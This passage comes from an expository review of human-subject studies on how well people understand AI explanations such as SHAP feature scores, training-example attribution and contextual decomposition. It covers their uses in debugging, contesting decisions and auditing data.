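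Showing people all three explanations together did not reliably help, even though the set contained the answer to every question. People tended to pick one favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation also often left the original misunderstanding in place.

Xuan and colleagues then built a version in which readers first learn that the current explanation cannot support their conclusion, and why, and only then see one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this version significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions for both SHAP bars and the curves. Nine interviews are too few to estimate how common the mistakes are. Haste or an unusual chart is unlikely to be the main cause, because participants had two minutes to study each explanation and the bars were a standard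 design.

### Training examples as support for decisions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared feature scores directly with training examples. Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI prediction. Half the cases came with feature scores and half with two similar training examples. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 62.5 percent of them.

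| Task | Person alone | AI with feature scores | AI with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People did better with examples than either they or the AI did alone. Feature scores made them follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong. The difference was clearest when both the AI and the person's first judgement were wrong. In these cases, people with examples reached the right answer 29 percent of the time on the income task and 21 percent on the profession task, compared with 4 and 9 percent with feature scores.

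Much of the benefit came from a warning sign in the display, which showed the correct answer and the AI's prediction for each training example. When the AI had misjudged both examples, most participants became suspicious of its prediction for the new case. In the study, the AI misjudged both examples only in cases where its new prediction was also wrong. A warning sign this reliable would be unusual in practice.

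This is only indirect evidence about influence functions, because Chen and colleagues computed the feature scores with LIME and chose the examples by similarity to the new case, not by influence on the model. A list of influential examples does not usually include the model's predictions for them. Adding those predictions would help less with a neural network that fits nearly all its training data correctly, because few of them would be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory and cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature scores. Such conflicts are common. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies for trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

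### What practitioners want from training-data attribution

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked ten people who worked with machine learning what they would use training-data attribution for. The participants worked in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous driving, and none had heard of the technique. Those who only used models had little interest in the training data or no time to examine it. Developers cared about it a great deal because they traced most of their models' errors to missing, outdated or wrongly labelled data.

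In a follow-up survey, 31 developers tried a mock debugging tool on a misclassified bird photograph and a wrong credit score. They could choose how many training examples to see, from one to ten, and which measure to rank them by.

Developers chose to see ten examples, the maximum, about 64 percent of the time, and nobody chose one or two. They said that a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their suspicion about its cause. They disagreed about what the ranking should measure. 38 percent of the choices were for the effect of removing the examples, 39 percent for the effect of giving them more weight, and 23 percent for the effect of changing their labels. Nobody asked for the leave-one-out effect of a single example, which is what research usually targets.

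These are preferences in an invented setting, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether any choice led to a better diagnosis. Some participants tried all the options and submitted the one with the largest gain in performance. But the preference for groups fits the technical evidence that influence rankings are more reliable for groups than for single examples.

Showing ten examples also requires choosing which ten. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) evaluates selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25 training examples, and notes that the criteria for a good selection depend on the application. *LoRIF* (2026) used a language model to rate how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each of 1,000 queries. Such ratings are quick to collect, but they measure visible relevance rather than influence, and they don't show what a person would conclude from the example.

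### Choosing the better of two models

Singh and colleagues tested ACD in 2018 with eleven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning class. The students had to tell an accurate model from a weakened copy, which the researchers had made by shuffling some of the weights. The shuffling lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 79.8 percent on film reviews, from 97.7 to 79.6 percent on handwritten digits, and from 42.8 to 32.3 percent on ImageNet photographs.

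In each comparison, a student saw explanations of both models' predictions for the same two inputs. The accurate model was right about only one input and the weakened model about only the other, so students couldn't tell which model was more accurate by counting correct answers. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each combination of the three datasets and four explanation methods.

On film reviews, only ACD and plain contextual decomposition beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. ACD did significantly better than Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than plain contextual decomposition, so adding the tree to the phrase scores had no clear benefit. On digits, ACD performed about as well as the other methods. On ImageNet, it was the only method to beat guessing, but the p-values for its lead over the others were between 0.07 and 0.15, so the lead could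 easily be due to chance. In a later chapter, Singh and colleagues repeat that ACD "substantially outperforms" the other methods on ImageNet but leave out the p-values.

Each method in the study also received only 33 answers per dataset, so few that guessing would usually score between 33 and 67 percent. All 33 answers concerned the same three sets of examples, so other sentences or photographs might have given a different result.

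Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a similar task with 796 people on Mechanical Turk and added a control that the ACD study lacked. Some participants saw a placebo, a chart of the usual design with random bars. The models predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made the second less accurate. Each participant made ten comparisons, with either 19 numeric features ("dense" data) or those 19 plus eight more, most of them categorical ("sparse" data). For ridge and lasso, two kinds of linear regression, the models' own coefficients served as the explanation.

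| Explanation | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP's 69.5 percent on sparse data is about 9 points higher than the result for the placebo, a chart of random bars. Comparing SHAP only with guessing would put the gain at almost 20 points. On dense data, the gain over the placebo is only 3 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with uninformative charts picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones.

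Ridge coefficients on sparse data did worse than random bars, so an explanation can be worse than useless. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people who trained with uninformative explanations were worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions than people who trained with none. In the Airbnb study, the number of features shown made no measurable difference, but the choice of listing mattered more than almost anything else. The effect of the listing is another reason to be cautious about the three sets of examples in the ACD study.

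### Trust and understanding

The students in the ACD study also ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the model. ACD's average rank on ImageNet was 3.5 out of 4, where 4 is best, and it also led significantly on film reviews. The survey asked students to give the most trusted method a 1, so the researchers presumably reversed the numbers. This result is statistically stronger than the one for choosing models, but it measures trust rather than the ability to choose the better model.

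The students ranked explanations of only correct predictions by the accurate model, so more trust was always appropriate. A method that made every prediction look sensible would have done just as well, but would have been dangerous when the model was wrong. To test whether ACD helps people trust a model only when they should, the researchers would also have had to show wrong predictions and check whether trust fell. The feature scores in Chen and colleagues' study failed a similar test, because people followed the AI's mistakes more often when they saw the scores.

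Researchers usually test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 people and a simulated classifier in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Participants saw a jagged line with a coloured band over the part that had supposedly determined the classification. The hidden rule was that a peak in the part that actually determined the class meant class A and a valley there meant class B. The band overlapped this part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on which of four groups the participant was in. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more lines and then described the rule.

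| Overlap | Average correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A less accurate band mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use it. With a perfect band, some participants predicted very well and others stayed near the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the band was 70 or 55 percent accurate, nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right. The difference between 100 and 85 percent accuracy was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small gains in faithfulness, such as those that separate competing methods in deletion tests, matter to readers.

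Even with a perfect band, 31 of 51 people named the wrong pattern and six named none. The band showed people where to look but not what mattered there. Jacovi and colleagues describe the same gap for highlighted words. Some people predicted well but described the wrong rule, so doing well on one test of understanding does not guarantee doing well on another.

People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only in the group with the perfect band. Users of a real method rarely know how correct its output is, so feeling that they understood it is weak evidence that they did. Several recent studies still rely on such ratings. For example, *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave KernelSHAP and two other explanations to ten novices and ten experts and measured usability and satisfaction.

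People also don't always perform best with the explanation they prefer. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) tested a method that explains image classifications by geometric shapes. Forty-three people saw only the parts of an image that an explanation had selected and guessed the object. They chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1 percent of trials, but guessed correctly slightly more often with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map (91.7 percent, against 89.7 percent with MorphoSHAP). Neither figure is strong evidence of how well people understood the classifier. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an explanation that wrongly selected the boat would help people guess "boat" but mislead them about how the classifier works.

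### Easier for whom, and for which task

None of these experiments compares SHAP, influence functions and contextual decomposition on the same task, so there is no general answer to which is easiest to understand. In their later chapter, Singh and colleagues argue that the question is "poorly specified without the context of a particular audience and problem".

How much an explanation helps depends on its audience. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated SHAP charts as much easier to understand when researchers added text suited to their background, while experts could read the charts directly and gained little from the text. Many studies also test unusually capable people. In *CoAX* (2026), 335 people tried to predict an AI's decisions with or without feature scores, after another 165 were excluded for failing a simple comprehension check. Because the check removed about a third of the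 participants, those who remained probably did better than an ordinary group of loan applicants would.

**Debugging.** A developer can understand all three kinds of explanation and, more importantly, can test a conclusion by editing the input or retraining the model. Some of the developers in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews already used feature attribution to examine single errors or to check that a model's reasoning looked sensible. Training examples help most when the developer suspects wrong labels, and phrase scores help most when the suspected problem is how the model handles negation. A misreading does less harm in debugging because the next experiment will often expose it.

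**Contesting a decision.** A rejected applicant usually has a single result and no way to rerun the model. SHAP bars can help the applicant challenge incorrect data. For example, if a large negative bar belongs to a debt the applicant has already repaid, they can ask for a new decision with the correct figure. The bars do not show what the new decision would be or what else the applicant should change, and Xuan and colleagues' participants got questions like these wrong. A list of influential training examples would contain other people's files, so it might support a claim that the lender used biased data, but it would not show the applicant what to correct in their own file. For a written application, a phrase tree could show that the model took a sentence out of context, but none of these studies tested a tree for that purpose, and none involved people contesting a real decision.

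**Auditing data.** Training examples are the easiest form of explanation to read, because anyone can see that an enthusiastic review labeled "negative" is mislabeled. But the retraining experiments showed that influential sentences often lack the property an auditor would look for, so people who judge by resemblance will dismiss some examples that matter and accept others that don't. An auditor who finds 40 wrong labels among the 500 highest-ranked reviews can correct them immediately, but should retrain the model without them before concluding that they caused the prediction.
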